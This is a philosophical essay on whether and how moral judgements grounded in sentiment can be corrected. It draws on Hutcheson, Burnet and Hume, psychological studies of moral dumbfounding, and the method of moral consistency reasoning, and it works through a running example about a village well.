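# How moral judgements based on sentiment can be corrected, and by what standard

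## Moral approval and the demand for a test

Moral sentimentalism is a family of views on which moral judgements, or moral facts, depend on feelings such as approval, guilt and resentment. It took shape in Britain in the early eighteenth century, first with the Earl of Shaftesbury and Francis Hutcheson and then with David Hume and Adam Smith. Its main rival is moral rationalism. Gert explains in *Moral sentimentalism* (2015) that rationalists look for the foundation of morality in the human capacity for reason, and often mean the same capacity that gives us logic and mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), the two main attractions of sentimentalism are that it makes sense of the practical side of morality and that it finds a place for morality in a naturalistic picture of the world. Sentimentalists have more difficulty explaining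 how moral judgements can be objective. If a judgement rests on a feeling, and people's feelings differ, it isn't obvious what would make one of them mistaken.

Suppose a woman hears that a magistrate has closed the well in her village, feels disapproval and says that he did wrong. She may later learn that the water was poisoned. She may also learn that the magistrate's brother sells water, that she praised a similar closure last year, and that her neighbours disagree with her about this one. She is also related to a family that used the well, which she has always known but hasn't thought about when judging the magistrate.

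All sentimentalists think that her disapproval is central to her judgement, but they disagree about how. Expressivists hold that she expresses her disapproval of the closure when she calls it wrong. Dispositionalists hold that she reports that she, or people generally, are disposed to disapprove of such acts. Defenders of fitting-attitude views hold that she says the closure merits disapproval, whether or not anybody feels it.

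These versions, of which Gert counts six, differ in how far they allow a moral judgement to be mistaken. An expression of feeling isn't true or false on the face of it, though quasi-realists, who are more elaborate expressivists, try to explain why we may talk as if it were. A report about dispositions can be false, for instance if the woman mistakes a foul mood for her settled attitude to closed wells. If she claims that the closure merits disapproval, her feeling itself can be wrong about the closure, but this version needs an explanation of what it means for an act to merit a feeling.

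Sentimentalists also differ over which part of morality feelings account for. They can hold that feelings cause moral judgements, that feelings make up those judgements, that moral facts refer to feelings, or that moral justification ends in feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these claims as logically independent. Someone who thinks only that feelings cause moral judgements can still check the judgements against something else. If justification ends in feelings, it is much less clear what a check would be.

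### Correction and mere change

Moral feelings change for many reasons. The woman may stop condemning the magistrate because she has slept well, has come to like him, or is bored with the subject after a month. Her judgement has then changed, but she has no reason to think it better. A correction is a change that makes a judgement better by some standard, and a standard of correction determines which of two conflicting judgements is better.

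Almost anyone would say that she begins to correct her judgement when she learns that the water was poisoned. But this improves her judgement only if it matters morally whether people drink poison, and for a sentimentalist her conviction that it matters is ultimately a matter of feeling too. It is less clear that her other discoveries correct anything. Her neighbours' disagreement might alert her to something she missed, or it might just wear her down. When she remembers last year's praise, she can tell that her two verdicts are hard to reconcile, but not which one to give up. An independent standard, one that does not depend on anyone's feelings, actual or idealised, would settle these questions, but sentimentalists appear to have done without one from the start.

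### Burnet's letters

In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), Hutcheson, who then ran an academy for Protestant Dissenters in Dublin, argued that we have a *moral sense*. This is a capacity to feel approval or disapproval when we consider someone's motives and actions, without first working out what we stand to gain. He compared it with the outer senses and held that we can't decide what to approve, just as we can't decide to find honey bitter. Gilbert Burnet, a churchman and chaplain to George I, saw the difficulty with this view almost at once.

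Burnet replied in the *London Journal*, and the two men argued there from April to December, Burnet as "Philaretus" and Hutcheson as "Philanthropus". Burnet agreed that approval is pleasant. But in a passage quoted in *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense* (Boeker 2022), he said he lacked "some further test, some more certain rule" for judging whether his moral sense was right. Until he had one, he could not enjoy the pleasure without "a secret uneasiness". He thought there had to be "something antecedent to justify it", that is, a standard in place before the feeling.

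Burnet's second complaint was about certainty. He argued that if a moral proposition ultimately rests on natural affections or a moral sense, it rests on something nobody has proved, and no demonstration can start from there. A proposition founded on reason, he argued, rests on a self-evident principle, as in mathematics.

Boeker sees the first complaint as a version of the general problem that perceivers can misrepresent things. How well the comparison fits depends on what the moral sense does. If it detects goodness that was already there, it can make errors, and Burnet's question about its accuracy was sensible. If an action's goodness just consists in its causing approval in creatures like us, there is much less for the sense to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* shows that Hutcheson's texts offer support for both views. In 1728 he wrote that things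 are called good or evil because they cause pleasant or unpleasant perceptions. In the later *System of Moral Philosophy* he wrote that a beautiful form pleases us because it is already beautiful, and that admiring virtue is similar. The twentieth-century philosopher William Frankena even read him as an early expressivist, an interpretation the encyclopedia rejects.

On any of these readings, the demand for a test leads to a dilemma. If the test rests on sentiment, we are checking one feeling against another, and anyone who doubted the first has much the same reason to doubt the second, so the procedure seems circular. If the test doesn't depend on sentiment at all, anyone who has it can apply it directly to the closing of the well, and it's hard to see why the feeling was needed.

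Neither half is quite as strong as it sounds. People do check one feeling against another, such as an angry one against a calm one, or their own against a friend's. They can discover a conflict that way, but they need something more to tell which feeling is at fault. As for the other half, a moral sense might still be quick and useful after its owner had found a better test. Burnet himself allowed that natural affections and the moral sense tend to agree with reason, since the Creator had designed them well. But the feeling would then be only a convenient sign of right and wrong, with no authority of its own, which is a defeat for a sentimentalist of Hutcheson's kind.

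### Hutcheson's reply

Hutcheson gave a fuller answer three years later in *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728), a volume that also contains his *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*. He considers the argument that we need a standard prior to the senses because the senses deceive us. He replies that we also misjudge the size of things by sight and use reasoning to correct the mistake, yet nobody concludes that the idea of size comes from reason instead of the senses. His reply shows that moral ideas needn't come from reason just because the moral sense can err, but it doesn't supply the test that Burnet was asking for.

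Hutcheson also directs the demand for justification back at those who make it. If asked why anyone should approve of pursuing the public good, someone may answer that God pursues it. If asked why we should approve of going along with God, they may answer that he is our benefactor. But then they must explain why we should approve of going along with a benefactor. Hutcheson thinks we eventually reach something that we approve of without a further reason, much as we like a pleasant fruit. He concludes that all justifying reasons presuppose a moral sense. Burnet could accept that justifications end somewhere and still say that they end in a self-evident principle, so on this point the two were deadlocked.

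Hutcheson also argues that moral praise and blame do not apply to the moral sense itself, just as our ability to taste things is neither sweet nor bitter. If one person approves of benevolence and another of malice, each will at first think the other's sense perverted. A rational observer with no moral sense could work out that the first person will tend to win the love and help of others and that the second will tend to draw their hatred. It could call the first constitution more advantageous, as we call a liking for wholesome food healthy, but it would find no moral goodness in either. If the observer had affections, it would also have a preference, which would depend on those affections. A benevolent observer would want everyone to have the first kind of sense, while a malicious one would want them to have the second, if it had nothing to fear from the results.

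The comparison with taste is open to question, because tasting has no flavour, but people often approve or disapprove of one another's approvals. Hutcheson himself says some thirty pages later, in discussing merit, that we condemn a person who does not approve what we approve. He explains that we presume the other person's moral sense to be like our own, and so attribute the difference to a lack of kindness towards the agent, or to some bad affection that hides the agent's virtues. We therefore blame the person's affections and not their moral sense. This explanation is consistent, but it works only if everyone's moral sense really is alike. If someone approved of malice with a clear head, Hutcheson could say that such a sense was disadvantageous, or that the rest of us would find it unnatural, but not that it was mistaken.

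### Four questions in place of one

So how do we know that our moral sense is right? Hutcheson asks what "right" means here, and goes through the possible answers.

A moral judgement may mean that we approve of something, and we know by consciousness that we approve. The woman in the village, for example, knows that she disapproves. If someone asks whether we approve of our approving, one reply is to ask how we know that we are pleased when we are pleased.

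Or it may mean that we will go on approving. This depends partly on whether our moral sense will stay as it is, and he thinks we are as sure of that as of gravitation. It also depends on whether we have looked carefully into the action's likely effects. He concedes that we can't always know the tendency of our own actions. But we can know that we sincerely tried to find out, and a person who tried will not later condemn herself for harm she couldn't have foreseen. If we don't try, we may well come to condemn what we now approve. The same holds for judging other people. If the woman never asked why the magistrate closed the well, she may stop disapproving when she learns the reason.

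John Balguy, another rationalist, attacked the assumption of a constant moral sense in the same year. He complained that Hutcheson's scheme makes virtue depend on instincts that the Creator could alter or invert at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Hutcheson by replying that a benevolent God would never have given us a disposition to praise cruelty. That may be right, but Balguy could grant that the moral sense will never change and still ask what makes its judgements right.

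A third meaning is that other people will approve too. Hutcheson says "we can be sure upon no Scheme" that they will, rationalism included, but he thinks it highly probable. People's moral senses are fairly uniform, and people are more likely to judge an agent's intentions correctly than incorrectly, so most observers should come to approve of an action that really is kind and useful. If the neighbours side with the magistrate, one of the parties has probably misread him.

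Last, we may be asking whether following our approval will make us happy. We call a taste wrong in this sense when it makes us enjoy food that will later hurt or kill us. Hutcheson leaves this question to the ancient and modern moralists who had argued that virtue is in our interest.

Facts could answer all four questions, at least in principle. We can tell by introspection whether we approve, predict whether we will go on approving, and ask others what they think. Finding out whether approving as we do makes us happy would take a great deal of evidence about how lives go, but it is evidence of an ordinary kind. The attraction of the method is that none of this requires an independent standard.

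The answers can conflict, though. Suppose the woman disapproves and always will, but her neighbours don't, and quarrelling with a magistrate is making her miserable. Is her moral sense right about the well? Two answers count in favour and two against, and Hutcheson doesn't rank the questions. He probably saw no need to, since he believed that God had arranged human nature so that kindness, general approval and private happiness go together. A sentimentalist who doesn't share that belief needs some way to choose among them when they conflict.

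Burnet would say that something is missing even where all four answers agree. In an imaginary village, everyone approves of driving out strangers, always will, and prospers by it. Hutcheson would doubt that such a village could exist, because he thought that human beings naturally approve of kindness. That is a doubt about human nature, so Burnet could still ask whether the imaginary villagers are right to approve. Hutcheson would ask what "right" means here. If it means "agreeable to reason", he would ask which truth the approval agrees with, since there are as many truths about robbery as about the protection of property. This is a fair challenge to an opponent who can't define his term, but it doesn't prove that the term is meaningless. People could ask whether a ring was really gold long before anyone had defined gold. And a sentimentalist who thinks that moral judgements ascribe merit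 can't dismiss Burnet's question at all, because on that view the moral question is whether the expulsions merit approval.

Hutcheson also considered whether a moral sense might be out of order, as a sick person's palate can be. He says that reason often corrects our beliefs about what an action will do and why the agent did it, but he doubted that anyone could find a case in which the approval itself had gone wrong while those beliefs stayed the same. If it happened, he knew of only two ways reasoning could help: reminding the person of what she used to approve, and telling her what people in general feel. Both remedies rely on more sentiments, either her own earlier ones or other people's current ones, and Burnet would have wanted a test for those as well.

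## Correcting beliefs about consequences and motives

Hutcheson gives reason a large role in morals. In section IV of the *Illustrations*, he lists what people might want to prove about actions. They might ask whether every observer approves of certain actions, and whether those actions have a quality in common. Hutcheson thinks we can answer both questions with little reasoning, by consulting our own sentiments and other people's, and that the common quality is kindness. People might also ask what self-interested motives there are for serving the public, or which actions really show kindness or do the most public good. He calls this last question "the largest Field" for reasoning, and he expects us to correct our moral judgements by answering it.

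### Three parts of an idea

According to Hutcheson, our idea of an action has three parts. The first is the outward motion, which we perceive with our senses, together with its tendency to make people happy or miserable, which we often have to infer. The second is our opinion of the agent's affections, which we also infer. The third is the approval or disapproval we feel, depending on whether we take those affections to be kind "in their just Degree", deficient, or malicious. The first two parts represent something outside the observer, so they can be false. He thinks approval, like the pleasure of a tune, doesn't represent anything outside her.

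Reason can correct the first two parts directly, but neither reason nor the will can produce approval on demand. Hutcheson points out that condemning people is unpleasant, so if we could choose whether to approve, we would always do so. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson’s Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, explains that for Hutcheson approval is an effect of believing that an act was benevolent, not a conclusion from that belief. To correct an approval, then, we correct the beliefs that cause it and expect the feeling to follow. Hutcheson gives the examples of punishing a child and executing a criminal, which a compassionate person may rashly think cruel. By reasoning, she may discover that they do more good than harm overall, and then "the same moral Sense" may lead her to approve.

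The example of the village well shows how the parts can be separated. Suppose the woman at first believes that the magistrate boarded up the well, that the water was good, and that he did it for a share of his brother's profits from selling water. She disapproves of what he did.

First she learns that a clerk boarded up the well while the magistrate was away and knew nothing about it. She no longer has anything to blame the magistrate for, though she may now blame the clerk.

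Now suppose the magistrate did do it, but the woman notices that the households falling ill are those that used the well. She works out that the water was poisoned, so closing the well saved lives. If she still thinks he knew nothing about the poison and wanted the money, she will be glad the well is closed but think no better of him. Hutcheson says that probably no one would approve of a useful action as virtuous if it was done only from self-love. He also imagines someone who stabs a stranger for no reason, when the stranger happens to be a robber. The public gains, but Hutcheson doubts that anyone would see merit in the act.

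Or suppose the water was good, but the magistrate had it tested, was wrongly told it was poisoned, and wanted to protect the village. She will think closing the well was a mistake, but not a malicious one. She has full grounds for approval only if she changes both beliefs and concludes that he closed a poisoned well because he knew it was poisoned and cared about the people drinking from it. On Hutcheson's view, approval responds to benevolence, so an action's tendency matters largely as evidence of what the agent wanted.

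The case is harder if the magistrate takes no money and closes a good well out of love for his poor brother. Hutcheson observes that we sometimes condemn actions that come from kindness to particular people, because of their bad effects on larger societies. But the woman might know exactly how much the magistrate cares about his brother and about the village, and still have to decide whether he cares about the village enough. Hutcheson assumes that there is an answer when he writes of a "just Degree" of kindness. If her answer comes from her moral sense, reasoning can provide no further fact to settle her disagreement with a neighbour whose moral sense gives a different one.

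### The parity argument

Rationalists could take all this correcting as evidence that the idea of virtue came from reason in the first place. Hutcheson's reply to Burnet about misjudging size by sight applies here too, and written out in full it has five steps:

1. Reason often corrects what our senses report about size, shape, colour and taste.
2. Nobody concludes that our ideas of size or colour come from reason, or that we could have them without any senses.
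3. So reason can correct a report without being the source of the ideas in it.
4. Reason also corrects our approvals, by correcting our beliefs about actions and agents.
5. So the fact that reason corrects our approvals does not show that approval comes from reason.

The conclusion follows, but Burnet could accept all five steps and look for another argument that approval comes from reason.

The comparison is less helpful in explaining what makes a change a correction. Hutcheson divides the ideas we get from the senses into two groups. Ideas of extension, number and motion are images of something external, while ideas of colour, sound and taste are only perceptions in our minds. If the woman thinks a distant building is small, she can walk up to it and measure it, and her new idea will represent its size better than the old one. If she is ill and sweet water tastes bitter to her, there is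 no sweetness in the water for a better idea to resemble. Hutcheson says that in such cases we describe the object by our ordinary perceptions, or by those of other people in good health. He puts approval in the second group, with colour, sound and taste.

The parity argument still holds, because colour is as good a counterexample as size. If jaundice made everything look yellow, as people once believed, a doctor could explain to a patient that his sheets were white. Nobody would think that the idea of white came from the doctor's reasoning. But the doctor would be relying on a standard of healthy sight, and the parity argument doesn't provide a corresponding standard for approval. A sentimentalist who wants to explain more than where moral ideas come from will need an account of the normal moral observer.

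Moral correction also differs from the correction of sight because it can change the first impression. An oar half under water still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight, and the man with jaundice still sees yellow. In Hutcheson's example of the execution, however, he expects the compassionate person's feeling to change. This is because the moral sense responds to beliefs. As Tilley notes, Hutcheson classes it as an internal sense, since moral ideas arise only after some previous idea. When the belief changes, the moral sense has something new to respond to.

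If it works, this corrects a sentiment more thoroughly than we can correct how things look to us. But it depends on the psychological fact that people's approvals change when their beliefs do. If the woman still disapproved after every relevant belief had changed, she wouldn't be contradicting herself, because her disapproval was never a conclusion from those beliefs.

### Hume on unreasonable passions

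Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that no passion can conflict with reason in its own right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* illustrates his argument with anger at a friend who has betrayed us. The anger is a response to the betrayal, but it doesn't represent the betrayal or anything else. Reason deals only in truth and falsehood, and only what represents something can be true or false. When we call a passion unreasonable, we mean that it rests on a false belief or has made us choose the wrong means to what we want.

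The woman's anger is unreasonable in the first way if she is angry because she wrongly thinks the water was good. It is unreasonable in the second way if she wants the village children to have safe water and so tears the boards off a poisoned well. Mistakes about means matter a great deal to what she does next, but less to her approval or disapproval of the magistrate, because neither is a plan for getting anything.

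Hume notoriously denied that it is contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. According to the encyclopedia, he meant that reason alone could not condemn this preference, not that we have no basis for condemning it. He thought a being with no concern for anyone's suffering would not care which outcome occurred. But he also thought that we need reason to learn the facts about the people we judge, and that our evaluations will be inaccurate without it.

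He also says, optimistically, in the *Treatise* that passions yield as soon as we see that they were based on a mistake. But a feeling may not be based on the belief that a person cites for it. If the woman has hated the magistrate ever since he fined her father, she may mention the water whenever she complains about him, yet hate him just as much without it. Proof that the well was poisoned would then refute her argument without changing her feeling. How often moral feelings are like this is an empirical question.

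### Moral dumbfounding

In an unpublished manuscript from 2000, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described interviews which suggested that this happens often. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, they gave undergraduates at the University of Virginia three stories to judge and two tasks to do. In one story, someone could save a loved one's life only by stealing, and the researchers expected the students to weigh this up calmly. The other two stories were about incest and cannibalism. The tasks were to drink juice in which the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away one's soul. The researchers expected these two stories and both tasks to provoke strong reactions that the students would be unable to explain. They called this moral dumbfounding.

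In the incest story, which became famous, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark decide to have sex while on holiday from college. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer to each other. When students condemned them, the experimenter played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned inbreeding, he pointed to the contraception. If a student mentioned emotional damage, he replied that there hadn't been any. At first 20 per cent of the 31 students said what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did, a difference of about four people. Many of the rest ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew that it was. Stanley et al. (2019) note that researchers have found similar effects with other taboos, such as eating a pet dog.

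Haidt explained the result in Humean terms, saying that people feel a flash of revulsion, judge at once that the act is wrong, and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, Hutcheson has two problems. First, the students kept their disapproval after losing the beliefs that were supposed to support it. Second, they disapproved of two people who, as far as the story goes, were kind to each other and hurt nobody, although Hutcheson thought we disapprove of malice or a lack of kindness.

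In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that the students had lost those beliefs. They first asked 24 undergraduates to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable they found parts of the story. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 for their relationship coming to no harm and 20 for there being no bad consequences for them or the people close to them.

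The researchers then interviewed 28 students themselves. Of these, 21 disapproved, and none of them changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. But they dropped most of their reasons, picking an average of 0.3 from a printed list where they had earlier picked about two. At some point, 15 of them chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria these students looked dumbfounded, yet all 21 said at the end that they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of those questioned explained that they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there had been no harm.

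On this evidence, the interviews didn't correct anyone's beliefs. It's as though someone told the woman to assume the water was poisoned, showed her no evidence, and then was surprised that she was still angry.

In their last study, Royzman and his co-authors surveyed 53 students several times over a semester. They were looking for people with no reason left to disapprove, who believed both that the siblings came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. They found 14, of whom only four had judged the act wrong, compared with about 32 of the other 39. In interviews, one of the four said that he had only meant to report the prevailing norm. One woman withdrew her judgement about the siblings, and another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. The other man admitted that his answers were inconsistent but kept them all. The researchers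 concluded that one of the 53 students was truly dumbfounded.

That figure is a bit misleading, since only 14 of the 53 could have qualified. With so few people, it's hard to say how common dumbfounding is among those who really lack reasons. I'd put more weight on the difference between the 14 and the rest, which is roughly what Hutcheson would expect.

This is only a correlation, though. The students answered the questions about harm four weeks after they judged the siblings, and Royzman and colleagues concede that people may infer harm from a prior feeling that something is wrong. If the woman believes the closure will hurt the village because she already disapproves of it, correcting that belief may only lead her to look for another.

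In the same study, 42 per cent of the students held that breaking an established norm is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. No fact about Julie and Mark's later happiness would correct their disapproval. But when the researchers asked for a further reason, about 71 per cent of them appealed to bad consequences in general. These students' disapproval may then depend on beliefs about what a whole practice tends to cause, which reason can also correct.

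Other researchers still treat dumbfounding as real. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* quote a 2008 report by Haidt and Björklund that a distracting task made people more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgements or make them easier to persuade. The notes also cite evidence from 2023 that distraction has an effect. Perhaps people's judgements don't depend on the reasons they lose when distracted, or perhaps distraction only stops them from putting into words a belief in harm that they still hold.

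Upbringing might also explain why some feelings resist correction. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, people learn that taboo acts are wrong by hearing others call them wrong, usually without any discussion of why. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, give the example of a Scottish petitions committee that took less than a minute in January 2016 to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. Disapproval learned this way may never have depended on a belief about harm, in which case correcting such beliefs won't change it. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when justifying their judgement of a person who did something harmless but offensive than when justifying their judgement of the act. This gives some support to Hutcheson, who always thought that the person's affections are what we judge.

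### Arguments and time to think

People may also need time to change their minds, and an interviewer who keeps contradicting them doesn't allow it. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave participants a story about incest between consenting adult siblings, with either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some participants had extra time to think before answering. According to Sykora et al., in *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*, there were 142 participants from a Harvard study pool, and the strength of the argument made no difference unless they had the extra time. This suggested that good arguments can change even a strong moral feeling if people stop to think.

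The result has not held up well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students, who had either two minutes to think or none. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time affected how acceptable they found the siblings' behaviour. In the second, with 717 students, the strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for those who had time to think.

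Paxton and his co-authors also found that people favoured the greater good more often in moral dilemmas if they first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few puzzles with tempting wrong answers. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a replication atlas, lists two failed attempts to replicate their 2012 work, and in one of them the puzzles did not have this effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a later study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

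These experiments test Hutcheson's kind of correction only indirectly. In the incest experiments, everyone read about the same behaviour, and the arguments gave them a different way to think about it rather than new evidence about what had happened. A better test would give people evidence about what an agent did or intended, check that they believed it, and then measure whether their feelings changed. None of the studies above did all three. Everyday experience mostly supports Hutcheson, since people stop being angry with a friend who missed dinner when they hear that he was in hospital.

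When a feeling persists despite new facts, Hutcheson can sometimes say that the person hasn't fully taken them in. He thought that even our best affections, when they grow violent, can make us incapable of calmly considering an action's whole tendency. But he can't say this every time, or no feeling could ever count as having failed to follow a belief.

### Agreement on every fact

Suppose feelings do usually follow beliefs, and the woman and her neighbour have both investigated carefully. They agree that the water was poisoned, that the magistrate knew it, that he closed the well to protect the village, and that he didn't consult anyone first. The neighbour approves, and the woman still disapproves.

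Hutcheson would suspect a hidden disagreement about the facts. Perhaps she takes the magistrate's silence for contempt and the neighbour takes it for haste. This is worth checking, and it would often be the explanation. But they might agree about his motives too. Both might think that he cared about the villagers' lives but not much about their opinions, and differ only over whether that was kind enough.

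For Hume, neither feeling is unreasonable, since neither rests on a false belief. Hutcheson says that knowing what corn does for the human body may lead a kind person to teach farming, while knowing what arsenic does may lead a malicious one to do great harm. He adds that without a moral sense, such knowledge wouldn't make us approve of one action more than its opposite. So the woman and her neighbour won't settle their disagreement by learning more about the well. She might do better to ask what she thought of the last official who acted without consulting anyone.

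## Checking a judgement against earlier ones

If the woman looks back at what she thought of other officials, she is using one of the two remedies Hutcheson allowed for a disordered moral sense, which he described as "suggesting to its Remembrance its former Approbations". A precedent is an earlier approval or disapproval of a similar case that a judge uses to check a present one.

The disorder he had in mind is a kind of inconsistency over time, in which a person's feelings about an agent change although the agent's affections seem to her the same. Memory is well suited to detecting this. But if a person had calmly approved of malice since childhood, her past judgements would all agree with her present ones, and she would find nothing wrong by searching her memory.

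### What she can learn from a precedent

Suppose that last year the woman praised a steward for closing a poisoned well in the next village. Like the magistrate, he acted to protect people and didn't ask them first. Now she condemns the magistrate for what looks like the same thing.

She should first ask whether she still approves of the steward. If she doesn't, she has changed her mind about officials who don't consult, and her verdict on the magistrate agrees with everything she now feels. It may be worth finding out why she changed, since she may have learned something or just grown irritable, but having once praised the steward gives her no reason to do so again. People who lost their taste for public executions also departed from their earlier judgements, and a rule of sticking to precedent would have counted against them.

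If she still approves of the steward, she is treating similar cases differently. Unless she can find a relevant difference between the two closures, she has to give up at least one of her verdicts. She can't tell which from the conflict alone.

A longer record might seem to help. Suppose she has approved of three officials who closed wells without consulting anyone and disapproves only of the magistrate, and that each of her verdicts independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If such closures are right, the chance that she would judge the first three correctly and the fourth incorrectly is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 10 per cent. If they are wrong, the chance of the same verdicts is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.6 per cent. Her record is 16 times as likely if the closures are right, so she should drop her complaint unless she had a strong reason at the start to think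 them wrong.

But both assumptions are doubtful. One person's verdicts are rarely independent of each other. If she approved of all three officials out of deference to officials, her three approvals are little more evidence than one. And we can't say that she is right 80 per cent of the time until we know what makes a verdict right. We can find out how often a cheap thermometer is wrong by comparing it with a better one, but a sentimentalist who has only precedents can only compare them with each other.

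### Moral consistency reasoning

In 2012 the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described what they call moral consistency reasoning, a more careful way of handling these conflicts. According to Paulo's *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2019), they mean it to describe both how people resolve conflicts between their moral responses and how they should.

They call the woman's responses *practically inconsistent* because the cases are similar and she couldn't have acted on both responses if there had been only one case. She would like to see the steward rewarded and the magistrate punished, and nobody could sensibly do both to one man for one act. Her judgements don't contradict each other, since "the steward did right" and "the magistrate did wrong" are about different people and could both be true. This definition of inconsistency suits sentimentalists because it covers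 emotions and motives as well as beliefs.

Campbell and Kumar assume that people have a fast, automatic and emotional way of responding to cases, and a slow and deliberate one. Their method has five steps:

1. The woman responds quickly to both cases, with approval of the steward and disapproval of the magistrate.
2. On reflection she notices that the cases are alike and her responses are not. She looks for a difference that might explain this, and consults her feelings about whether it matters.
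3. If it doesn't seem to matter, the inconsistency bothers her and she wants to get rid of it.
4. She either revises whichever response is less tenable or thinks of another difference.
5. If she has thought of another difference, she tests it on a new case, real or imagined, and starts again.

She may notice that the steward's well was eight miles away and the magistrate's was her own, but that doesn't seem to matter. Then she remembers that the steward closed his well on the morning of a feast, when there was no time to call a meeting, whereas the magistrate had a week. This difference does seem to matter, so she tests it by imagining that the steward also had a week. If she would then think less of him, the difference explains her responses, and she can keep both verdicts. If she would praise him just as warmly, she wasn't responding to the shortage of time and has to look for another difference.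 If she finds none, she must give up either her praise or her complaint.

Campbell and Kumar's example is the true story of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed, snow-blind, at a family's door while the Nazis were hunting him. The mother very reluctantly concluded that they would have to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder the family if they discovered the rescue. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The thought of anyone giving up Marius repelled the whole family. They could see no morally relevant difference between the two young men, so they decided to help Jan despite the danger.

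Most readers will think the mother's judgement improved, but consistency alone didn't improve it. As Campbell acknowledges, she could have been just as consistent by answering that the family in Oslo ought to hand over Marius too. Paulo explains that she revised her view of Jan because she was much more certain about Marius. Presumably she was so certain because she loved him, yet in other settings we treat such love as a reason to discount a mother's verdict. If Marius were on trial for theft, nobody would let her be the judge. It is plausible that her love made her see what it means to hand a person over, after fear had hidden it from her. But that is a claim about which feelings help us see a case clearly, and she could not have learned it just by comparing Jan with Marius.

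Paulo gives several reasons to be consistent. If two moral beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false. People also want to feel that they have integrity, and they distrust those whose moral responses they can't predict. The first reason won't persuade a sentimentalist who doubts that moral judgements are true or false. The other two don't depend on moral truth, but a person can be predictable and still judge badly, and the woman could satisfy both equally well by turning against the steward or by forgiving the magistrate.

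In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May count this method among the kinds of reasoning that can lead to progressive changes in people's attitudes and behaviour, on issues such as charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat. How much moral change it has caused is disputed. Even if it has caused a great deal, we would need some standard other than consistency to call the changes progressive.

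### Which differences are relevant

No two cases are alike in every way. The magistrate is taller than the steward, closed his well on a Tuesday, and once fined the woman's father. The woman can reach a conclusion only if she sets some of these differences aside as irrelevant, and that requires a moral judgement. Paulo criticises Campbell and Kumar on this point, arguing that we need an independent understanding of which similarities are relevant before we can compare our responses. On Campbell and Kumar's own account, the woman's sense of what is relevant comes largely from her feelings, which are what she was trying to check.

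Paulo illustrates the method with an argument by Peter Singer. Most of us think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a nearby pond to avoid ruining a new suit. Many of us also think it acceptable to buy luxuries with money that could feed a starving child in a distant country. Someone may say that distance makes the difference, but Singer expects us to find on reflection that it doesn't. Someone may also object that many other people could feed the starving child. Singer responds by adding a crowd standing round the pond doing nothing, and argues that their failure to help doesn't excuse ours.

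This is persuasive to readers who share Singer's feelings about distance and crowds. But if a man still thinks, after reflection, that distance matters in every case he considers, he is not being inconsistent, and Singer would need a different argument against him. The woman's neighbour might think that it makes no difference how long the magistrate had, as long as the villagers survived. He and the woman could each judge a hundred cases consistently and still disagree about the magistrate. The imaginary villagers who drive out strangers could also pass this test of consistency, if they regard being a stranger as relevant and make no exceptions.

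The search for relevant differences is still useful. If the woman says that an official with a week to spare should consult people, she has to apply this to officials she likes. Suppose her cousin is the miller, and he diverted the stream last spring after thinking about it for a month and telling no one. If she doesn't mind what he did, she probably made up the point about time as an excuse for condemning the magistrate. People who compare many cases are likely to catch themselves making such excuses, but they are much less likely to discover a prejudice that they apply evenly.

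The method helps less when there is only one case to think about. Paulo mentions the student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether he should look after his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. The student felt strongly about both, and both feelings seem appropriate. Caring for a mother and joining an army are not similar cases, so he has no practical inconsistency to remove.

Paulo proposes to go further by borrowing from the common law, in which judges decide a case by stating a rule, and later judges apply the rule or refine it when a new case differs. Hutcheson allowed for something similar. He denied that the moral sense is itself a rule, but he said that our understanding may find a rule by reflecting on it. A rule is easier to examine than a long list of verdicts, and in John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, principles and judgements can each be grounds for revising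 the other. But if the woman's rule just summarises her approvals, she has no more reason to trust it than she had to trust them.

### Mistakes about one's own verdicts

So far the woman has known what she thought of the steward, but people can misremember their earlier verdicts. They can also remember a verdict correctly without noticing that they have become stricter since. And sometimes they judge two cases as they do only because of the order in which they heard about them. Keeping a diary of her moral judgements would protect the woman against some of these problems better than others.

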